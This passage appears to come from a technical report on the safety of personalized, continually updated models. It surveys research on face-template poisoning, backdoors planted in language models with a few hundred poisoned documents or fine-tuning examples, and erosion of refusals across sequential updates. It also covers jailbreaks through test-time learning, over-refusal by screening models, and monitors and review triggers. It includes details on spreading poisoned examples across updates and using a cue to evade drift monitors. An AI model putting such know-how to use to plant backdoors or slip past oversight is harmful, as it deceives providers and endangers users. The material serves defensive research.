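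In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) measured how much these choices matter with modern face recognition. They used a single update policy, the infinite window, and varied the matching method and the weight given to recent samples. Two of the methods compared a new sample with either the average of the stored samples or the nearest one. The third was a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the owner's samples. They tested each method with equal weights and with weights that favoured recent samples, the newest counting about 148 times as much as the oldest.

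Lovisotto and colleagues combined these methods with three neural networks, FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and tested them on VGGFace2, a large collection of photographs. They used 100 of its 500 test identities to set the thresholds. They split the other 400 equally into attackers and victims and drew 1,000 random pairs from them. Each template started with ten pictures, and any sample good enough to unlock the system could also update the template.

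The attackers had one photograph of the victim but did not know the stored template. They could alter their appearance in front of the camera but not feed data directly into the system. In the main experiment, they knew the neural network, the matching method and the thresholds. An attack counted as successful when the system accepted more than half of the attacker's unaltered pictures. The table gives the range of success rates across the three networks, with failed attempts included in the total.

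| Matching method | Weighting | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Equal | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Average | Favours recent | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Nearest sample | Equal | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Nearest sample | Favours recent | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Support vector machine | Equal | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| Support vector machine | Favours recent | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

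Under the same kind of per-update limit, anywhere from 1% to 98% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt. A provider can therefore tell little about how exposed its system is from the size of the largest permitted update alone. Favouring recent data made the early stages of an attack much more effective. This is a concern for personal models because recent interactions are often the best guide to what a user wants now.

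Attackers who did not know the network had to plan with a different one, and their success rate after ten attempts fell to between 5% and 30%. Most failures occurred because the attacker could not produce any sample that the system would accept. Only about 2% of pairs failed because ten attempts were too few, so the update rule did little to stop attackers once the system had accepted a first sample.

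The study simulated its attacks using stored photographs, so the success rates may be too high for attacks on a physical camera. It also did not test Face ID. Lovisotto and colleagues consider Face ID's update process similar to the one they studied, but their policy never discards a sample, whereas Apple says Face ID's samples expire.

### Why the owner would not notice

Under a finite window, the attacker's face gradually replaces the owner's, and the system starts locking the owner out. Lovisotto and colleagues report that in the 2013 study, the system rejected the owner more than 40% of the time after five malicious samples and more than 90% after ten. An owner would soon complain or enrol again.

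With the infinite window, the owner's old samples stayed in the template, and the system rejected the owner about as often as before. It also rejected other strangers almost as well as before, because the accepted region had grown mainly towards the intruder. Standard accuracy tests would therefore have shown very little sign that the template now admitted an intruder.

This is a problem for Kloft and Laskov's false-alarm defence, which restores an earlier version when the system begins to reject ordinary data. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that no such rejections occur here, and that a phone usually has no separate set of the owner's pictures to test with. The equivalent in a personal language model would be a new behaviour that appears while all the old ones remain intact.

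### Comparing the directions of successive updates

Lovisotto and colleagues proposed looking at the direction of updates as well as their size. Let c be the centre of the owner's template and let xᵢ be the i-th new sample. The difference Δᵢ = c − xᵢ gives the direction between them. The detector then calculates the cosine of the angle between two consecutive differences:

cos θ = (Δᵢ · Δᵢ₊₁) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δᵢ₊₁‖)

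The dot product in the numerator is large when the two differences point the same way, and dividing by their lengths removes the effect of size. The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If two samples each lie 0.9 radii from the centre, a check on single samples gives the same result whether they are on the same side or opposite sides, but the cosine distinguishes the two cases. An attacker's samples have to keep moving towards one particular face, so consecutive ones tend to have a high cosine. When the cosine exceeds a threshold, the system removes the suspicious samples and restores the template.

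Honest updates can also move a template in a consistent direction. To measure how often this would cause false alarms, Lovisotto and colleagues assembled 1,132,994 honest updates from the victims' own photographs. They grouped these into sequences in which the person was about the same age, held their head at a similar angle, had facial hair, or wore glasses or sunglasses. They compared consecutive samples in these sequences with consecutive samples from the attacks.

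With all the honest sequences pooled, they report an equal error rate of 7.7% for FaceNet, 7.9% for ResNet-50 and 5.4% for VGG16. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of honest pairs the detector flags equals the share of malicious pairs it misses. Glasses were the hardest case, with rates of 11.3% to 14.6%. Sunglasses in particular shift a face's features in a very regular way, perhaps because they were rare in the networks' training pictures.

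With the threshold set at the overall equal error rate, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second attempt, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's unaltered pictures. The 99% covers only the earliest pair in an attack, while the miss rate of 5% to 8% covers pairs from all stages, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

These detection results are for systems that compare samples with the average and weight them equally. Lovisotto and colleagues state that results were similar for the other methods, but the detector needs two samples to make a comparison. In a system that matches against the nearest sample, the first sample alone let in 38% to 98% of attackers. Restoring the template at the second attempt would shut them out again, but they could have used the phone in between.

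The study's attackers also did not try to avoid the new test, so its detection rate may be lower against someone who knows about it. Because the test compares only neighbouring updates, it does not measure how far the template has moved overall. It would work best alongside a cumulative trigger that measures distance from a reference state.

A false-alarm rate of 7.7% does little harm on a phone, which just skips learning from about one legitimate sample in thirteen. But if each of those cases went to a human reviewer, the earlier example of 100 million personal models with one update a week would produce 7.7 million unnecessary reviews every week. The rate in everyday use could be lower, because the sequences grouped similar pictures together, or higher, because pictures taken minutes apart resemble each other more than pictures drawn at random from the same group.

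### Holding a model near a reference

An older defence, from Biggio, Fumera and colleagues' *Adversarial biometric recognition* (2015), uses a cumulative trigger to limit the combined effect of a few updates. As Lovisotto and colleagues describe it, the system draws a sphere around the current template. If a short run of updates moves the template's centre outside the sphere, the system discards those updates and restores the previous centre. Lovisotto and colleagues object that a new beard can also move the owner's samples to a separate region, so the sphere would block legitimate learning. Slower drift could still continue from one sphere to the next unless the system also kept a fixed reference state.

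Recent work on typing patterns uses a softer restraint. Dibya, Minar and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*, built a login system that recognizes people by the rhythm in which they type a password. The main network stays frozen, and only an adapter of 512 parameters changes. The training process keeps ten candidate adapters and prefers those with a high score:

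score = separation − λ·D(A, A_anchor)

Separation measures how much farther impostors' samples lie from the genuine user than the user's own samples do. D is the distance between a candidate adapter A and a trusted reference adapter, the "trust anchor", and λ sets the penalty for moving away from it. Dibya and colleagues intend this penalty to prevent a takeover by an impostor who gradually imitates the user.

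The penalty discourages drift but does not firmly limit it. If λ were 0.1, an improvement of 1 in separation would offset the penalty for a move of up to 10 units. A provider that wants a guaranteed limit would have to add a cumulative trigger on D itself.

Dibya and colleagues tested the system on 133 people who typed the same password over 110 days, and found that two thirds changed their typing speed significantly. The equal error rate was 3.77% on sessions recorded after the enrolment period. However, the impostors were all other people typing normally, without trying to imitate anyone. The study shows that a small adapter with an anchor can recognize people whose habits change, but it provides no evidence that the anchor stops deliberate drift.

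### An intruder's face and an owner's preferences

In all the face studies, the attacker is an outsider who wants access to somebody else's template. Asking for a passcode before each update is a good defence against an outsider, but it doesn't stop a steering user, who owns the account and knows the passcode. The outsider also has only a few chances to stand in front of the phone, and the owner's genuine samples may interrupt the sequence, but neither obstacle hinders a steering user.

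A face recognition template can also be checked against the owner's actual face. If the template becomes suspect, the owner can enrol again, and the system can discard everything it learned between the two enrolments. Preferences have no equivalent procedure, because someone who becomes a vegetarian or takes up a new profession has no "real" earlier self for the model to return to. Restoring the reference state would erase changes they legitimately wanted.

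The direction test would probably also cause more false alarms for preferences than for faces. A face mostly varies around a stable average, apart from slow ageing and occasional changes such as sunglasses. A person learning a language or moving towards a new political outlook may change in one direction for years, which is the pattern the test flags.

Engineers train face networks to place pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart, so distances and angles between features have a known meaning. Nothing guarantees this for the weights of a language-model adapter. Before using a direction test on a personal language model, a provider would have to find a measurement in which steered updates point in the same direction.

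## How little poisoned data a language model needs

When a detector or face template is an average of samples, honest samples offset the opponent's, so the opponent's share of the data matters a great deal. A language model, however, can learn a narrow habit from a few dozen examples while the rest of its behaviour stays much the same. For such habits, the number of examples matters far more than their share of the data.

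The best-studied case is the backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, usually a rare phrase. Researchers call this cue a trigger, but it is unrelated to a review trigger. Without the cue the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses "efficiency" for the relation between how much data an attacker has to poison and how successful the attack is. Earlier work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, usually expressed the amount of poisoned data as a percentage.

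### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the amount of poisoned data an attack needs should be measured as a percentage of the training data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each got about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each model's training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

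Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents to train models to produce gibberish after a cue. They measured the effect with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the cue meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. In the smallest model, 100 documents failed even though they made up about 0.0014% of the tokens, almost nine times the share that 250 documents had in the largest model, where they worked.

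In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a cue. Across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. However, it took more examples when many of them fell into the same training step. The researchers suspect that the model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps. If the same is true of personal models, examples spread over several updates could be more effective than the same number in one update, so a provider should count suspect examples across updates instead of restarting the count each time.

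Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives some reason for that caution. With 0.01% or 0.0005% of the data poisoned, the cue worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the models had been trained further to become assistants. Even 0.0005% is three times the share that was enough to produce the gibberish backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model. However, the 2026 results come from single runs, and Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor before any such further training.

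### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, is closer to how a personal adapter is trained. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, which paired harmful requests containing a cue with compliant answers. The model learned to comply with harmful requests when the cue was present and still refused them when it was absent. The number of poisoned examples this took barely changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

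They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where teaching compliance took more examples than with Llama. For the switch to German, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these German runs. With n examples in total, of which β are poisoned,

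success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Each further poisoned example makes the exponent 0.9^β smaller, and as the exponent approaches zero, the success rate approaches 100%. The dataset size, n, affects only the base and has a weak influence. To keep the success rate at 80% while n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples, β, has to rise by about 17%. The formula gives 80% success at 32 and 37 poisoned examples respectively, which is fewer than in the actual runs. The researchers also warn that small changes in the data could produce a different equation, so the formula is a guide to the trend and should not be used to set a limit.

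The learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. In runs with 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A low learning rate therefore gives a provider some protection but, like a large window in an anomaly detector, it also slows personalization for honest users.

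The order of the data also mattered. In the Llama experiments, poisoned examples had the strongest effect when they were spread evenly through training. At the end of training, it took more of them to work, around 100. At the start, they were mostly ineffective because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. In one test, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack's success to almost zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples had come before.

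Examples that contradicted the backdoor weakened it much faster. About 100 German questions with English answers brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%. A provider that knows what a backdoor does can therefore weaken it with few examples. Without that knowledge, the provider has to rely on a lot of ordinary clean data, and in a personal model the user decides how much of that data arrives and when.

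### Percentage limits and count limits

Suppose a filter marks suspect interactions, and a provider orders a review when their number passes a limit. The limit can be a percentage of the user's history or a fixed count. The table compares a 1% limit with a limit of 20 interactions, a number chosen only for illustration.

| Interactions in the history | Suspect examples that a 1% limit allows | Share of the history that 20 examples make up |
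|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.02% |

At 1,000 interactions, the 1% limit allows 10 suspect examples, which is stricter than the count limit of 20. By 9,000 it allows 90, enough for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and by 100,000 it allows 1,000. Because the 1% limit loosens as interactions accumulate, a user who has behaved normally for years has the most room for poisoned examples. The count limit stays at 20 if it covers the whole period since the last review, but it would allow 1,040 in a year if it applied to each weekly update separately.

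A fixed count has a different weakness because it also accumulates false alarms. Suppose the filter wrongly marks one honest interaction in 1,000. A typical honest user would then reach the limit of 20 after about 20,000 interactions, or 1,000 days at 20 a day. Across 100 million personal models, that would produce about 700,000 unnecessary reviews a week. At ten minutes per review, these would occupy roughly 2,900 full-time reviewers.

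The provider could instead limit how far the number of marked interactions exceeds the expected number of false marks. After 100,000 interactions, the filter would have marked about 100 honest ones, give or take 10. An honest user would rarely exceed a limit of 130, which would typically leave room for about 30 poisoned examples. That room grows with the square root of the number of interactions, much more slowly than under a percentage limit. The margin would have to be wider if false marks come in clusters, as they might for a nurse who asks about drug doses every working day.

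Choosing a limit is difficult because the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with backdoors that make an agent issue hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, even when nearly half the data was poisoned, and backdoors became common only from about 1,000 examples. This supports using a count rather than a percentage, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The results also mean that a limit suited to one behaviour could be ten times too high or too low for another.

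Some poisoned examples are also more effective than others. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) held the number of poisoned examples fixed and found that the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used. A provider that sets its limit by testing randomly chosen examples will underestimate the worst case.

### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

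Unlike the ordinary points in Kloft and Laskov's detector, clean examples do not directly oppose a backdoor. They lack the cue, so they do not show how the model should behave when the cue appears. This would explain why 100 contradictory examples achieved more than thousands of clean ones.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding clean data similar to the poisoned data can even strengthen a backdoor. The researchers instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user named Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German, and a second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the instruction. This copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael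 and to none of the others.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the cue (the name) always occur together, so training can attribute the German habit to either, and it favours the task. Clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the cue as the better explanation. In their model, the fraction of the habit that carries over to ordinary prompts with the cue is

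L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents the resistance to attributing the habit to the task, and c the resistance to attributing it to the cue. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task (q = 1) raises L to 0.76. But with only 100 poisoned examples, L never exceeds 0.06, however much clean data there is. The experiments also showed a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 for Qwen3-8B.

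This complicates the idea of mixing the provider's own data into every update, which limits drift in a simple detector. When the threat is a backdoor, provider data that closely resemble the user's might sharpen the link between cue and behaviour. Less similar data carried less of this risk in the experiments. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Their evidence comes from small models and purpose-built datasets, so mixing may still be worthwhile, but a provider would have to test its own mixture.

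The same experiments expose a gap in data filtering. A limit on the number of poisoned examples only covers those the filter recognizes, and nothing in a list of numbers looks suspect. Training a test model on a suspicious batch alone could also miss the problem, because the batch may have no effect until it is combined with the rest of the user's history. The provider therefore has to test the model trained on all the data.

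### Broad shifts in behaviour

A change that affects everything a model does takes more poisoned data than a backdoor, because clean examples contradict the poisoned ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines models that become harmful in general after training on bad examples from one narrow field. With 6,000 examples in total, mild general misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the computer code was bad. At 5%, or 300 bad examples, the tests showed no misalignment, although 300 is several times the number that gave GPT-3.5-turbo a German backdoor.

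General loss of quality also depends on the share of training text that is corrupted. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately C·ε^a, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a depend on the model and its stage of training. Since a is positive, adding clean data to a fixed amount of corrupted text reduces the damage.

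The division between narrow and broad changes isn't perfect. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study of training on human preferences in which a backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. Even so, a provider has reason to use both a percentage limit for broad changes, such as the loss of refusals over successive updates, and a count limit for behaviours tied to a cue.

### When the user supplies the whole history

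In Souly and colleagues' study, attackers add documents to a corpus that thousands of other people also write. If a personal model trains only on its own user's data, thresholds of 25% or 75% offer no protection by themselves, and fifty to ninety examples could fit into a week of ordinary conversation. These figures apply to training, not to written memories.

The user's reason for wanting a backdoor would also differ. An outsider uses a cue to hide the behaviour from the model's owner, but a steering user is the owner and may simply want the behaviour all the time. Fendley and colleagues' framework includes such attacks, which need no cue when the model is in use. A cue could still hide a behaviour from reviewers. If a cumulative trigger measures drift by comparing the model's answers on a fixed list of prompts, the measured distance may hardly change when none of those prompts contains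 the cue.

Reviewers cannot treat every conditional behaviour as suspicious, because legitimate personalization often produces it too. A user may want short answers at work and long ones at home, or a different tone in messages to a particular friend. Reviewers have to find out what the model does under each condition, including conditions they could identify only from the user's history.

Measuring activity inside a model may help find changes that test prompts miss. In the misalignment study, an internal feature associated with "toxic persona" text was already substantially more active when 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. The researchers also reversed the broad misalignment caused by insecure code by training on about 120 examples of secure code, so a problem caught early could take little data to repair. However, they knew which misalignment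 to look for, and a provider monitoring personal models often wouldn't.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) takes a more general approach and compares a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. An automated investigator used the differences to work out what the training had been about. Mixing unrelated chat data into the training set weakened the traces, but the investigator still did better than the strongest comparison method, which had 50 interactions with the model. A provider could make the same comparison between a personal model and its reference state. The traces would probably be fainter than in these experiments, since a real user's history covers many subjects and the suspect part may be very small.

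## Language models updated step by step

A provider that updates a model repeatedly can test it after each update to see how the losses accumulate. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, tested Llama-2-7B-Chat this way. It is an open model from Meta that refuses most harmful requests. They used LoRA to train it on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then computer code, with 5,000 ordinary, harmless examples of each.

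After each subject, they calculated a safety score from 0 to 100. It averages how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthfully it answers questions that invite common misconceptions, and how little social bias its answers show. Under ordinary LoRA training, the score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then to 61.5 and 43.6.

### Three drops below a 20-point limit

The three updates lower the score by 13.1, 16.8 and 17.9 points. Suppose the provider reviews the model whenever a single update lowers the score by 20 points or more. That trigger would never fire, even though the model loses 47.8 points in total, more than half its original score. A cumulative trigger with the same 20-point limit, measured from the original 91.4, would fire after the legal training, when the total loss reaches 29.9 points.

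Guo and colleagues also extended the sequence to finance and science and compared several training methods. One of these, SafeGrad, removes the part of each training step that conflicts with safety. Another mixes 10% safety examples into the training data. The table gives average scores over five runs.

| Training method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science | Largest single drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
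| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 | 9.0 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 8.8 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 2.7 |

Lowering the per-update limit to 10 points would catch ordinary training after the first subject. It would still miss SafeGrad and the mixed data, which lose 37.1 and 40.5 points over the five updates but never 10 in a single update. A limit of 2 points would catch every method in the table, but measurement error makes it impractical. A refusal rate near 90%, measured on 200 prompts, has a standard error of about 2 points, so the trigger would often fire on an unchanged model if the provider drew new prompts each time. A loss of 20 or 30 points from a fixed starting score is far larger than that error.

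The erosion did not depend much on the order of the subjects. Ordinary training ended between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orderings of the first three subjects. A second open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, fell from 88.7 to 39.2.

These updates are much larger than a personal model would normally receive. A user with 20 interactions a day would take 250 days to produce 5,000 examples, and the training went over each example three times. A weekly update on 140 interactions would probably cause a drop of far less than 13 points, so a per-update trigger would be even less likely to fire.

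### How SafeAnchor limits the loss

SafeAnchor begins by finding out which changes to the adapter would affect safety. It takes 500 example conversations, in which an assistant refuses harmful requests and helps with harmless ones. For each, it calculates the gradient g, the direction in which the adapter's weights would have to move to make that answer more likely. It then combines the gradients into a matrix:

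F = (1/500)·Σ g·gᵀ

SafeAnchor uses an estimate of the Fisher information matrix, whose main eigenvectors are the directions in which changing the adapter weights most affects the safe answers. It keeps enough of these directions to account for 90% of the total variation. That took only about eight directions per layer, even in layers with 131,072 adapter weights.

During training on a new subject, SafeAnchor removes the part of each step that lies along those directions. If the columns of V are the safety directions and g is now the gradient for the new subject, the training step uses

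g′ = g − V·Vᵀ·g

Suppose an adapter has two weights and safety depends only on the first. SafeAnchor would change a step of (3, 4) to (0, 4), so the model can still learn through the second weight. In layers that matter less for safety, SafeAnchor keeps some of what it would otherwise remove.

Another term in the training objective penalizes changes in the model's answers to the 500 examples. It compares the model with its version from before the current subject, so on its own it would let small changes add up across subjects.

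After each subject, SafeAnchor tests the model on 200 other harmful prompts. If the score is below 95% of its original value, SafeAnchor retrains the model for 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current subject, then tests it again. This check is a cumulative trigger with a fixed reference state, but it starts an automatic repair instead of a review. Finally, SafeAnchor recalculates the safety directions, which may have shifted during training, and merges them with the old ones.

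After three subjects, the safety score was 85.2. The model learned the new subjects nearly as well as under ordinary training, averaging 61.4 on the subject tests against 62.7. Mixing in safety examples left a safety score of 64.8, a loss of 26.6 points rather than 47.8. This broadly matches the theory of simple detectors, which predicts that a small share of provider data slows drift without stopping it.

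*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports better results for a related method, replay, which keeps training a model on stored examples while it learns new material. Replay preserved safety best among the methods compared, even when much of the new data was harmful. However, Guo and colleagues point out that those experiments covered only one round of training at a time, so they did not measure how safety losses accumulate.

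Guo and colleagues added SafeAnchor's parts one at a time to see how much each contributed. Strict removal of the safety directions raised the final score from 43.6 to 79.6, and relaxing the rule in some layers raised it to 82.4. The penalty on changed answers brought it to 83.7, and the trigger and repair added the last 1.5 points.

The figures for the trigger are inconsistent. It fired in three of 15 training rounds, once after law and twice after code, and every repair brought the score back above the limit, which Guo and colleagues calculate as 0.95 × 91.4 = 86.83. Yet the average final score of 85.2 is below that limit. The two runs repaired after the code training averaged 89.0, so for all five runs to average 85.2, the other three would have to average about 82.7, which should have set off the trigger.

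The trigger may have used the refusal rate on its 200 prompts, while 85.2 is the combined safety score. But the 91.4 in the calculation is also a combined score, and Guo and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. So the evidence for the trigger is weaker than the evidence for removing safety directions.

They also tested the finished models against adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an optimization program adds to a harmful request to make a refusal less likely. SafeAnchor's model still refused 78.4% of these requests, compared with 54.6% for SafeGrad, 49.3% for the mixed data and 31.2% for ordinary training. They ran the attack for 20 optimization steps instead of the usual 500 to save computing time, so a full attack would probably succeed more often.

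The attack came only after training had finished. A steering user would choose training data to wear down the model's safety, but nobody did that here. Such a user might also aim for a behaviour that none of the 500 safety examples cover, and SafeAnchor might then not identify the directions it needs to protect.

Testing after every update would also take a lot of computing power. SafeAnchor's test took 4.8 minutes on a machine with two graphics processors. Testing 100 million personal models, each updated once a week, would keep about 48,000 such machines running around the clock. A provider could instead test each model after every tenth update and compare its score with a fixed starting score, because any earlier loss would still show up at the next test.

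### Smaller steps or different examples

Gradient clipping works like a per-update limit within training, shrinking any step that is too large. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested whether clipping protects safety. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on four harmless datasets in turn and measured how often the model answered harmful requests unsafely. Averaged over the stages of training, the rate was 36.7% with their ordinary settings and 31.2% with the best clipping limit.

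Choosing which examples to learn from worked much better. Bach and colleagues' method trains only on the 20% of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median size, which reduced the rate of unsafe answers to 10.2%. The examples with the largest gradients had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, which conflict with the model's tendency to answer at length. Selection drops these examples, while clipping only shortens the steps they cause without changing their direction.

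The results varied widely between runs and stages, and the method was less effective on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the unsafe rate fell from 44.2% to 18.3%. It also made training about 50% slower. All the data were harmless, so the experiments do not show whether a steering user could get past the filter with examples whose gradients are of ordinary size. If an honest user simply likes short answers, the model might fail to learn much of what they teach it.

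Bach and colleagues build on earlier research which found that a model's safety stays nearly constant as its weights move away from their original values, then collapses abruptly at a certain distance. Guo and colleagues' scores declined more steadily, perhaps because each of their updates was so large. If a model's safety does collapse abruptly, its safety score will change little beforehand, so the provider would also need to track how far the weights have moved from the reference state.

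### A chat model that learns from every message

In *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the user deliberately chooses data to move the model. The study tests this in test-time learning, in which a model keeps training while people use it. The researchers built a chat service that answers each message and then takes one training step on that message, changing an adapter for the rest of the session. The service trains only on the user's messages, not on its own replies, and the user has no access beyond the chat window.

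Each session has 12 messages, which escalate from a harmless opening to a harmful request. The service trains an adapter on the first 11 and uses it to answer the twelfth. Feng and colleagues sent the same 12 messages to the same model with updates on and with updates off. The model's earlier replies can differ between the two sessions, so the comparison measures the full effect of the updates, including any effect through those replies.

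They repeated this for 100 harmful requests on four open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Another language model judged whether each final answer complied. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded with one try and with ten, where a request counted as a success if at least one of the ten answers complied.

| Model | One answer, updates off | One answer, updates on | Ten tries, updates off | Ten tries, updates on |
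|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, updates raised the success rate by 13.00 percentage points for a single answer and by 22.25 points for ten tries. With only 100 requests, chance could account for part of the difference on any one model, but the rate rose for all four on both measures. The models already had this weakness without updates, as the conversation alone produced a compliant single answer 34% of the time on average.

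Most of the increase disappeared when the service still answered the original messages but learned from other text, such as harmless questions on the same topic. A provider can therefore decide separately which messages a model answers and which it learns from.

Feng and colleagues also swapped conversations and adapters between sessions to separate their effects. On Qwen3-8B, 67% of requests succeeded within ten tries when the model had its original adapter and the conversation from the session without updates. Using the conversation from the updated session raised this to 80%, and using the updated adapter as well raised it to 85%.

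So a provider that reset the adapter but kept the conversation would leave much of the effect in place. The reference state for a personal model should include its weights and any saved conversations and written memory that the model can still read.

### Screening messages before the model learns from them

The first safeguard in the study was Qwen3Guard, a model from Alibaba that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Feng and colleagues ran it on each of the first 11 messages separately and ended the session at the first one it labelled unsafe. It flagged all 100 sessions before the final request, at turn 6.56 on average.

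By then, a typical session has contributed five or six updates. This service discards them when the session ends, but a persistent personal model would keep them unless the provider restored an earlier version. Screening therefore works best when the provider also stores a reference state.

Feng and colleagues report no screening results for benign sessions. They had 400 such sessions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, but used them only to test the other detector. Without a false-alarm rate, the result is hard to judge, because a screen that flagged everybody would also have caught all 100 attacks. The average of 6.56 is somewhat reassuring, since it means Qwen3Guard let through many of the milder early messages.

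Even a low false-alarm rate per message would affect many honest users. Suppose a screen wrongly flagged 4% of honest messages, independently of one another. It would end 36% of honest sessions within 11 messages. If the false alarms came in clusters, fewer sessions would end early, but the same users would be cut off repeatedly.

The error rate can be far higher for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), 8% of 100 such prompts went unanswered with the chat model alone, and 26% when a screening model with 8 billion parameters checked them first. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal, the figure was 35%.

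Part of the difficulty is the lack of an agreed line between acceptable and unacceptable messages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes inconsistent policies across screening models and test sets. Some allow a borderline prompt and rely on the model to answer it safely, while others block it even if the answer might have been harmless.

A provider can reduce the harm from false alarms by having the model answer a flagged message but not learn from it. An honest user then still gets a reply and loses only a little personalization. A phone can similarly skip learning from a doubtful picture of its owner's face. Feng and colleagues recommend checking messages before the model learns from them, but did not test this milder version. The model would still learn from every message before the first flag and from any later ones that the screen does not flag.

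### A detector that compares perplexity

A provider can also ignore the messages and measure what they did to the model. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, proposed a detector of this kind. The provider keeps a secret list of 100 harmful questions, each paired with a short compliant answer. For each pair i, it measures how much the perplexity of the answer falls between two versions of the model:

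D_i = perplexity before − perplexity after

A positive D_i means that the model has become more likely to give that answer. The detector then divides the average drop by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the drops vary across the list:

d = mean(D) / standard deviation(D)

If d exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the change. Calculating d requires only the two versions of the model, not the user's text, which would be an advantage where that text is private.

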